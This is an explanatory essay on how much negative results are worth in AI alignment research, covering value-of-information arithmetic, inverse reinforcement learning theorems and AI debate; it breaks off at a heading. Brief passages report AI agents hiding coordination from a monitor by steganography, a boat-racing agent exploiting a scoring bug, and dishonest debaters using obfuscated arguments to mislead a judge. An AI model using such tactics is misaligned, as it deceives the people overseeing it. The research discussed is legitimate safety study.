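# The value of negative results from failed AI alignment research

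## What a negative result is worth

AI alignment is research on making artificial-intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Researchers now approach the problem in many ways. Some train a model on people's preferences between its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Others generate the training feedback from a written list of principles (Constitutional AI), build monitors that watch a system's outputs and actions while it runs, or try to verify mathematically that a system will behave as intended. A sustained line of research like one of these is called an alignment agenda.

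A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what the researchers hoped. It lets people who were working on the approach, funding it or relying on it put their time and money elsewhere, though it doesn't make any AI system safer by itself. Some negative results show only that a particular attempt failed, while an infeasibility result supports the stronger claim that the approach cannot work under stated assumptions.

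### How much a failure rules out

The scope of a negative result is the set of approaches it rules out. Proofs tend to have the widest scope, because a theorem covers every method that meets its assumptions, including methods nobody has invented yet. Großmann collects several such proofs. One, by Agarwal (2026), is about checking whether a system has a given alignment property on every input it could receive. This is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, a simple type, which means no known method solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. It is undecidable for systems as expressive as a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

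That theorem rules out any agenda to build a universal alignment checker, but an agenda to build a checker for one restricted class of systems may still succeed. Großmann concedes that the theorems are about the worst case and that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify. His title claims more than the theorems he cites establish. In the body of the paper, he holds that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, while people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted ones. With any infeasibility result, it is worth checking whether the assumptions describe something people were actually going to build.

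A counterexample is narrower. It is a single case, real or constructed, in which the method as described gives the wrong outcome, and one is enough to refute the claim that the method always works. Motwani and colleagues (2024), whom Großmann cites, showed that AI agents can hide their coordination by steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking content. This refutes the claim that a monitor reading the agents' messages will see everything they plan together, but it doesn't rule out monitoring. Another model might reword each message before it reaches the recipient, and then somebody would have to look for a new counterexample. A counterexample that has gone unanswered for years is stronger evidence than a new one if people have tried to answer it, but age alone adds little.

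A null experiment, in which the hoped-for effect did not appear, is direct evidence only about the models, data and implementation used in the trial. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), also among Großmann's sources, tested classifiers meant to catch prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read) and found that they performed near chance against attacks that manipulate context. That result applies directly only to the classifiers and attacks tested. They also argue that any fixed policy must either admit such attacks or block legitimate requests. This would rule out many more defenses, but the near-chance scores do not establish it.

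When a group abandons an agenda without saying publicly whether the approach failed, the agenda has had an unannounced ending. Outsiders may learn only that the work stopped. The group may have found the approach hopeless, lost a grant or a lead researcher, or seen something better to do. An unannounced ending therefore doesn't strictly rule anything out, but it is some evidence that the agenda was a dead end (a line of research that cannot succeed, whether or not anyone knows it yet), since people presumably leave dead ends more often than they leave work that could succeed. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of that difference.

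### Value of information

Decision analysis, which applies probability and utility to practical choices, has long had a way to put a number on such evidence. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) considered a person who must choose among several acts, does not know the state of the world on which their consequences depend, and can pay for an experiment before choosing. Their fourth chapter defines the value of the information as the increase in utility from learning the outcome and changing the original choice. Ronald Howard developed the same idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked what a company should pay to learn it.

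The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something, compared with choosing without it:

V = Σ_z P(z) · max_a E(u | a, z) − max_a E(u | a)

Here *a* stands for the available choices, *z* for the possible outcomes of the research, *u* for the worth of what follows, and E for an expected value. The first term is the worth of the best choice for each possible outcome, averaged across outcomes and weighted by their probabilities. The second term is the expected worth of the best single choice without research. The two terms differ only because in the first the person chooses after seeing *z*. If the same choice is best whatever *z* turns out to be, the terms are equal and V is zero. Raiffa and Schlaifer use a graph to show that an outcome has a value of 0 if it leaves the original choice unchanged.

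V depends surprisingly little on how much uncertainty the research removes. In an example by Howard, in Howard and Matheson, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, and its expected profit is 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that profit. Knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, which is 27 times as much, although the range of that unknown is only twice as wide. Howard attributes the difference to control. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract. If it knows only its own cost, it can adjust its bid a little, somewhere between 1 and 1.5, but still doesn't know whether it will win. Similarly, a negative result in research may settle a deep question and be worth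 almost nothing, because it doesn't help anyone make a better choice.

### One hundred researcher-years

Suppose a field has 100 researcher-years to spend, and Agenda A is feasible with probability 0.3. This is the prior, the probability before any new evidence; the posterior is the probability afterwards. Each researcher-year on A yields 10 units of progress if A is feasible and none if it is not. The fallback, the work people would do if they left A, yields 2 units per researcher-year for certain.

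With no further information, A is worth 100 × 0.3 × 10 = 300 and the fallback is worth 200. The field should put everything into A, even though A will probably fail.

Now suppose somebody can find out at the start, with certainty, whether A is feasible. With probability 0.3 the answer is yes, so the field stays on A and gets 1,000. With probability 0.7 the answer is no, so the field moves to the fallback and gets 200. The expected total is 300 + 140 = 440, so perfect information is worth 140. All of that value comes from the case where A is infeasible, because if A is feasible, people do what they would have done anyway.

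Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same number using opportunity loss, the difference between the payoff of a choice and the payoff of the best choice given the truth. If a field stays on A and A is infeasible, the opportunity loss is 200. A is infeasible with probability 0.7, so the expected opportunity loss of staying is 0.7 × 200 = 140.

The value of the information depends on the fallback as much as on A. If the fallback yielded 1 per year, perfect information would be worth 70. If there were no useful fallback, it would be worth 0, because researchers would have nothing useful to switch to. The example also counts only researchers' time. A developer who had planned to rely on A when releasing a powerful system would need a separate calculation, because the decision to reconsider and its stakes are different.

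In Howard and Matheson's volume, Howard concludes that the value of clairvoyance is an upper bound on what anyone should spend on a real experiment on the same question. He thought the principle applied as much to setting up a research laboratory as to testing light bulbs. In the example, it is natural to measure that spending in research time. A perfect feasibility study that took *k* researcher-years, and produced nothing else of use, would leave 100 − *k* years worth 4.4 each on average. The field would break even if the study took about 32 researcher-years, nearly a third of its total effort.

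Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a test gives a negative result in 90% of cases where A is infeasible and 20% of cases where A is feasible. The negative results in the feasible cases are false negatives, which lead researchers to conclude wrongly that A cannot work.

1. The test reports failure with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.
2. After a reported failure, the posterior probability that A is feasible is 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.087. A is now worth about 87 against the fallback's 200, and effort moves to the fallback.
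3. With probability 0.31 the test reports no failure. The posterior is then 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.774, so the field stays on A, which is now worth about 774.
4. The expected total is 0.69 × 200 + 0.31 × 774, or about 378. Without the test it was 300, so the test is worth about 78.

The test is worth 62 less than perfect information. Missed failures account for 14 of that, because with probability 0.07 the field stays on an infeasible A and forgoes 200. False negatives account for the other 48. They are slightly rarer, with probability 0.06, but the field loses 800 each time by giving up a workable agenda worth 1,000 for a fallback worth 200. So the value of a reported failure drops quickly when a team may have carried out the test badly and the rate of false negatives is higher than it looks. Howard allows for this in his remarks on imperfect clairvoyance, in Howard and Matheson, where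 he lists incompetence and mendacity in the source alongside statistical noise.

Weaker evidence can shift opinion and still be worth nothing if it doesn't change which agenda the field should pursue. The field should leave A when the probability that it is feasible falls below 0.2, where A's expected yield per year equals the fallback's. Lowering the probability from 0.3 to 0.2 takes evidence that is at least 1.7 times as likely if A is infeasible as if it is feasible. For a failure reported by the test above, the ratio is 4.5. If a group stops work on A without announcing it, the ratio could easily be too low. Suppose that groups give up 90% of infeasible agendas but also 60% of feasible ones, because money runs out and people move on. The ratio is then 1.5, so after one group stops, the probability that A is feasible is still about 0.22 and A remains the best bet.

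If two groups both work on A and both stop, for unconnected reasons, the posterior falls to 0.16 and the field should move away from A. In this example, watching two groups is worth 27, although watching only one is worth nothing. Howard found a similar effect in the bidding problem, where knowing both unknowns is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96. In a small field, however, the requirement that the reasons be unconnected is hard to meet, and two groups that stop because they lost the same funder count as roughly one observation.

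### When nobody was on the agenda

If the prior probability that A is feasible is lowered to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, A is worth 100 and the fallback 200, so rational researchers are already working on the fallback. A proof that A is infeasible wouldn't change what they do, so the negative result is worth nothing, however difficult the proof was.

Research into A's feasibility would still have had some value before the result was known. With probability 0.1 it would have shown that A works, and the field would have moved to A and gained 800, so perfect information is worth 80. All of that value comes from the possibility of a positive result. Likewise, the imperfect test is worth 46 at this prior, all of it from the cases in which it reports no failure.

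| Prior that A is feasible | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information, before the research | Part that comes from learning that A is infeasible | Value once the field knows that A is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fallback | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | A | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.3 | A | 140 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.5 | A | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | A | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The expected value of a possible disproof is highest when a field's prior is slightly above 0.2, just enough for the field to commit. It falls as the prior rises, because the field considers a disproof less likely. A disproof that does arrive is worth the full 200 at any prior above 0.2.

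The zero in the top row depends on two simplifying assumptions. One is that all researchers share the same prior and act on it. In practice, one researcher may put A at 0.3 and work on it while a colleague puts it at 0.1 and does not, and a proof that A fails redirects only the first. A result's total value therefore depends on its reach, the share of the relevant research effort it can redirect.

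The other idealisation is that the hundredth researcher-year is worth as much as the first. Raiffa and Schlaifer say explicitly that this kind of sum requires costs and benefits in a common unit, and a utility that is linear in that unit. In their example, a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one can count the patients cured, both in the trial and afterwards. Alignment research has no unit that good, and its returns probably diminish, since the first few people on a neglected agenda are likely to learn more than the last few on a crowded one. With diminishing returns, it might be sensible to keep a handful of people on A even at a prior of 0.1. A proof would free them for other work, so the negative result would be worth a little instead of nothing.

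### Before and after the fact

At a prior of 0.3 that A is feasible, a funder deciding whether to pay for a feasibility study should use the figure of 140, because nobody yet knows how the study will come out. Once the field knows that A is infeasible, the knowledge is worth 200, the difference between what the 100 researcher-years will now produce and what they would have produced on A. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the second figure the conditional value of perfect information, which can be calculated only once the truth is known. They call the first the expected value of perfect information, which is the average of the conditional values, weighted by probability and calculated beforehand. Here the conditional values are 200 if A is infeasible and 0 if it is feasible, so the expected value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = 140.

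No field actually receives 140. Howard addressed this in a 1967 sequel, "Value of Information Lotteries", which Howard and Matheson also reprint. He pointed out that most decision makers want to see the whole spread of outcomes, not just the expected return, so he worked out probability distributions for the value of information. In his bidding problem, a company that knows its own cost has an expected profit of 28/96, but its actual profit is either zero or between 1/2 and 1.

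Confusing the two moments leads to wrong valuations. Someone who reviews a list of failed agendas and credits each study that exposed one with 200 will overrate such studies, because the list omits those that found A feasible and changed nothing. The 200 also assumes that all 100 researcher-years still lie ahead. If the field has already spent 60 of them on A before the proof is found, only 40 are left to redirect, and the proof is worth 80.

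With the imperfect test, the value of the research is 78 before it is done and about 113 after a reported failure. The 113 is the fallback's 200 minus the 87 that A would still be worth in expectation. It is an average, because moving to the fallback gains 200 if A is infeasible and loses 800 if A is feasible, and the field cannot yet tell which is true. On these figures, the field is right to move after a reported failure, but in roughly 9 out of 100 such cases it will have left an agenda that would have yielded five times as much as the fallback.

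## Inferring preferences from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Hand-written reward functions tend to leave out things the programmer cared about. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which an AI agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score more by crashing round in circles.

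Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to avoid this. A machine watches people act and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour. It could then pursue the same goals in new situations, perhaps better than the people it watched, which is hard for a machine that only copies their actions.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is difficult because people make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine that treated every action as a well-judged choice would infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Many algorithms allow for error by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions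 more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. But the student's mistake isn't random, because people regularly underestimate how long work will take.

A more ambitious approach assumes nothing about a person's mistakes and has the machine look for the simplest account of their wants and errors together. This applies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann set out to show that Occam's razor is not enough to work out what the person wants.

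### Planners and rewards

They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R holds what she wants. The planner *p* holds everything that turns wants into actions, including her skill, her biases and her blind spots. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The machine observes a person's policy π and has to infer their reward function R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows π perfectly, so it can predict every action the person would take and has nothing more to learn by watching.

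Suppose a chess player makes sound moves for most of a game, then leaves her queen where her opponent can take it, and loses. At least four planner-reward pairs fit what she did.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to win and plays badly | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Mostly sound, but overlooks some threats | Help her win |
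| She wants to lose, but always pursues the opposite of what she wants | −1 for a win, +1 for a loss | Reverses the reward, then plans like the flawed player above | Help her lose |
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward is | Anything at all |
| She wants to make exactly these moves | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward | Have her give up the queen again |

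The blunder alone is consistent with an expert trying to lose, but the sound moves earlier in the game are evidence against that, because such an expert would have lost sooner. They aren't evidence against the reversing planner in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so a negated planner with a negated reward function makes exactly the same moves as the original pair in every game.

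The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. Researchers already knew that several reward functions could explain the same actions. Some of that ambiguity is harmless (doubling every reward changes nothing), and an observer can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But more observation doesn't necessarily help when the agent's rationality is also unknown.

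A wrong guess about the reward can lead to large regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves and the most that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever a machine does when it knows nothing about the reward, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. In the chess example, suppose the machine can steer the game to either result and brings about a win with probability *q*. Its regret is 2 − 2*q* if the player wanted to win and 2*q* if she wanted to lose. The larger of these is always at least 1, which is half the worst possible regret of 2.

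### Why simplicity might not settle it

No Free Lunch theorems like this one usually stop applying once one assumes that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and the instruction to do that is short. So π is hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
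2. A short program can turn π into any of three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour but carry no real information about what the person wants. They are the player who wants nothing, the player who wants exactly the moves she makes, and the negated version of the latter.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant *c* of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Negating both halves of a pair also takes only a short program. So the true pair and its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse, differ in complexity by at most *c*.

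These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic operations are short. They also found that using measures that penalise long running times didn't remove the problem, although to show this for two of the three degenerate pairs they had to let the planner read the reward function's source code.

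Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The steps above do not establish this. Their separate argument is that an accurate account of human bias must contain a great deal of detail (such as why anchoring on an irrelevant number is stronger for chocolate than for wine), that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour despite centuries of trying.

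These reasons are weaker than the proofs. They show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might well work by representing what people want and how they plan, in which case the true pair would be the simplest. A small constant could also matter more than it seems. If a simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit of program, a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another. The proofs don't determine whether the true pair or its opposite would get that advantage, and the combined weight of many near-degenerate pairs may cancel it. Still, the claim in the paper's title depends on the conjecture as well as the theorem.

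### What the theorem leaves open

Even if the conjecture holds, the result rules out only learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. It does not apply to a machine that starts with some assumption about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, because people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

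The theorem also treats a person as a black box. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Somebody who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and so tell whether she wanted to win or lose. They would still have to assume that the quantities inside her head mean what they appear to mean.

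Improving a method can make a counterexample to it irrelevant, but the way past a valid theorem is to give up one of its assumptions. Shah and colleagues did this. They cite the impossibility result and a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then list the assumptions they add. One is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone is not enough, because someone who always wants the opposite and always plans in reverse is just as consistent. So Shah and colleagues also assume either that the person plans close to optimally or that the machine already knows the rewards for some tasks.

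The experiments used simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of simulated person was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each kind was tested with and without random noise, making 12 in total. A neural network served as the planner. Each inferred reward function was scored by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on it.

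| What the machine assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The collapse in the last row does not seem to be an ordinary training failure. Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and checked how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves. For the optimal demonstrator, the version with no starting point predicted 72% of moves correctly, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. It had learned the behaviour better despite learning very little about the preferences behind it, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

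Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact one, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. But the exact planner did badly on some noisy demonstrators and averaged only 72% across all 12, so the researchers' pessimism about learned planners applies mainly to people who make no random errors. The experiments used no human data. Biases don't always make inference harder once the machine knows what they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, while an optimist takes the risk and so reveals which reward is larger.

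### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any assumption simple enough to write down about how people act on their preferences will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how wrong it can be before the machine draws false conclusions. If the machine assumes that people act optimally, any departure from optimality removes the guarantee that its conclusions are correct. If it assumes that people are noisily rational, it still identifies the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under all the standard models, the guarantee fails if the machine is wrong about how heavily people discount future rewards or how the environment responds to their actions.

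In that paper, Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward function to rank exactly the same policies best as the true one did. They guessed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct answer. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that it need not. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike. They found that any mistake in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

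The reason is that one kind of change to the reward function has no effect on behaviour. It assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. For a person whose discount rate is γ, these additions cancel from one step to the next, leaving only a constant that depends on where she started. If her discount rate is really γ′, each step also adds an uncancelled (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, these extra terms can outweigh the original reward even when γ and γ′ are almost equal.

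This is a worst case, and a person's real reward function may contain no such enormous hidden term. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided that the true one stays in the set. The grid experiments suggest that ordinary cases can be very different. When Shah and colleagues wrongly assumed noisy rationality for a demonstrator that was also short-sighted, the score was still 91%. The 2024 theorems show that a good approximation to human error is not enough for a guarantee, which a developer of a powerful system might want. They don't imply that inverse reinforcement learning will usually fail.

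### Who changed course

The paper by Shah and colleagues is the clearest sign that the theorem changed anyone's work. They give the theorem as a reason for adding assumptions, and they changed the method while staying within inverse reinforcement learning. But they also cite Christiano's essay for the same basic point, so even here the theorem's effect is hard to separate from the essay's. Armstrong and Mindermann thank Shah in their acknowledgements and praise an anonymous manuscript, apparently an early version of the same experiments, as a promising first attempt.

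Skalse and Abate mention the theorem in one sentence of their 2024 paper. They say their motive is that the standard models plainly don't match human behaviour, which people knew without the theorem. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, combining it with other sources of data, and designing more robust algorithms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continued research on the problem.

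The theorem's reach was probably limited from the start. Researchers who already assumed noisy rationality were not relying on simplicity alone, so they had no reason to change their approach. The theorem could redirect only those who hoped to replace assumptions with data altogether, which Shah and colleagues describe as a natural suggestion among researchers. How many of them changed their plans is unknown, and finding out would require comparing what people in the field worked on before and after the theorem.

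### Lower bounds on agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), a more recent infeasibility result, shows how much depends on whether a theorem's assumptions fit the systems people build. It drops the silent observer and lets people and machines talk. Alice, a human, and Rob, a robot, start with different beliefs about a task and exchange messages, such as their current estimates of how good an outcome will be. They agree when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply because Rob can take Alice's messages as honest reports of her estimates, which already assumes something about how her behaviour relates to what she thinks.

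For one task and two agents, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the task. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and no one could exchange that many messages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier shown that two agents who start with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this case, however many states there are.

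The formula is an upper bound, so agreement takes no longer than this, but a faster method might exist. To show that agreement is infeasible, one needs a lower bound, which no method can beat. Nayebi also proves one, and describes it as showing that nothing can speed up alignment as the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. That is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants many AI systems to agree with many people about everything, but it doesn't by itself show that one person and one machine must work through all 10³⁰ states.

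Nayebi's main result assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, noiseless messages, and full knowledge of what each agent could distinguish at the start. No real person or AI system is like this. Nayebi replies that these assumptions describe a best case, so whatever is slow here will be slower in practice, and further results with limited computation and noisy messages do give exponentially worse times. This answers well the complaint that the agents are too clever, but it doesn't help with assumptions that make the problem harder than the one developers face. People may only need an AI system to agree with them about a limited set of decisions, and Nayebi accepts that alignment can be more feasible when there is a way around the explosion in the number of states.

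The assumption about starting beliefs seems to fit language models worst. The bound covers any pair of priors and has no term for how close they are. Aaronson's result covers identical priors, and Nayebi's formula applies the full D to all others, even when two agents already nearly agree. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably starts much closer to people's expectations than an arbitrary prior would.

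## Debate and obfuscated arguments

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as one solution, in which two AI systems are trained to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss.

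Suppose Alice and Bob are debating in front of a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but each side picks the points that most damage the other's case, so if Bali had a worse flaw, Alice would have raised it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, systems that learn to win will also learn to be honest.

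They supported the idea with a theorem. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a solution she is given. If she watches a debate between perfect players, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong number of primes below one million. She must also give the number below 500,000, so her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

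Bob has to know each time which half is wrong, and he always does because the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and said that whether debate works with people and real AI systems is partly an empirical question. In their own small experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

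### Debates between people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used people as both debaters and judges, because dialogue systems were then too weak to debate in ordinary language. The questions debated were physics problems. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one much easier physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

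Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them.

| What a dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged precise questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides state claims and objections, and the next round covers one claim and one objection |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The debaters may argue about which answer the claims really favour |
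| Said something vague and later chose the convenient meaning | The opponent may question an earlier copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate went on |
| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was right, and usually won | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

Nobody can copy a person, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer the questions instead.

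Barnes and Christiano could not repair one problem with debate, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere and that any particular step is probably fine.

In formal logic, a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by picking another statement, A, which neither side can settle and which has about a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions must be false, but nobody knows which. She can split each of them the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time, which gives four assertions with one false, then eight. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

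In a real debate, the statements also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published several examples but no success rate. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes and Christiano also acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Their new finding was that people could often exploit it in ordinary language, in a way that was hard to distinguish from honest argument.

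### One false step in a hundred

Suppose two arguments each have 100 steps, and an argument fails if any of its steps is false. Every step in the honest argument is true, while the dishonest argument has one false step, and neither debater knows which it is. Debate relied on the honest debater being able to find the flaw, since she could then expose it with one challenge. Because she can't, she has to challenge a step at random, and she finds the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a true step, as in the honest argument.

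Suppose the judge initially thinks that the argument in front of her is equally likely to be either one.

| Different steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw in the dishonest argument | Probability that the argument is honest if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

To be about 91% sure, the judge has to check 90 of the 100 steps. An argument that can survive some mistakes is much easier to check. If at least 25 of its 100 steps must be false for it to fail, ten random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false step in a failed argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions depend on long arguments that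 a few mistakes could overturn.

Length does not reliably distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because honest answers to the physics problems also needed long chains of reasoning. One honest argument had around 30 parts when less than half had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a part to favour the honest side. A reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the other side's argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert may suspect an argument only because she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

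### The same flaw in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a related agenda that uses no opponents. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with harder questions. Like debate, it depends on splitting reasoning into parts that people can handle, and other groups tested this kind of splitting directly with human participants.

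Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might also limit iterated amplification. A reply under their report explains that the equivalent in amplification is breaking a question into smaller ones that include some the system cannot answer. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a 600-digit number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges. The system cannot tell whether any given range contains a factor, but "no" is nearly always right. If it answers "no" for every range, the combined answer is that the number is prime, even if it isn't. Somebody who looked at a few of the answers would probably find nothing wrong.

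The claim that amplification shares debate's flaw rests on an argument rather than an experimental finding, so the case against amplification was weaker than the case against debate. It still affected the value of the negative result by giving more people reason to reconsider their plans. Amplification was also a natural fallback for anyone who gave up on debate, but switching gains little if both methods have the same flaw.

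### Writing the argument out in full

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate as a way around the problem. One debater writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge. The other points to a false step, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation doesn't work because each step is simple enough for the other debater to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than doing the task would take.

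The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impractical. Suppose an AI system has learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. Writing out only the 1,000 shortcuts and explaining the one the opponent chooses would take 2,000 steps, but it would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, because a dishonest debater could include shortcut claims that neither side can settle.

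The same analysis contains an attempted repair, which fails for some problems. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a huge number into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can multiply two large primes to make a new number whose factors he knows, then ask a fresh copy of Alice about it. If she claims to know that a range has no factor when Bob knows it has one, he has caught her claiming an ability she lacks. For this test, Bob has to make a problem that looks just like the original but has a solution only he knows, and he can't always do that. The counterexample is a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function, where making a solved instance is as hard as solving the puzzle.

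Barnes suggested in the comments that researchers might instead show that people can build obfuscated arguments only in particular, recognisable circumstances. According to another reply, a different protocol with better properties was coming.

### Estimating where the flaw is
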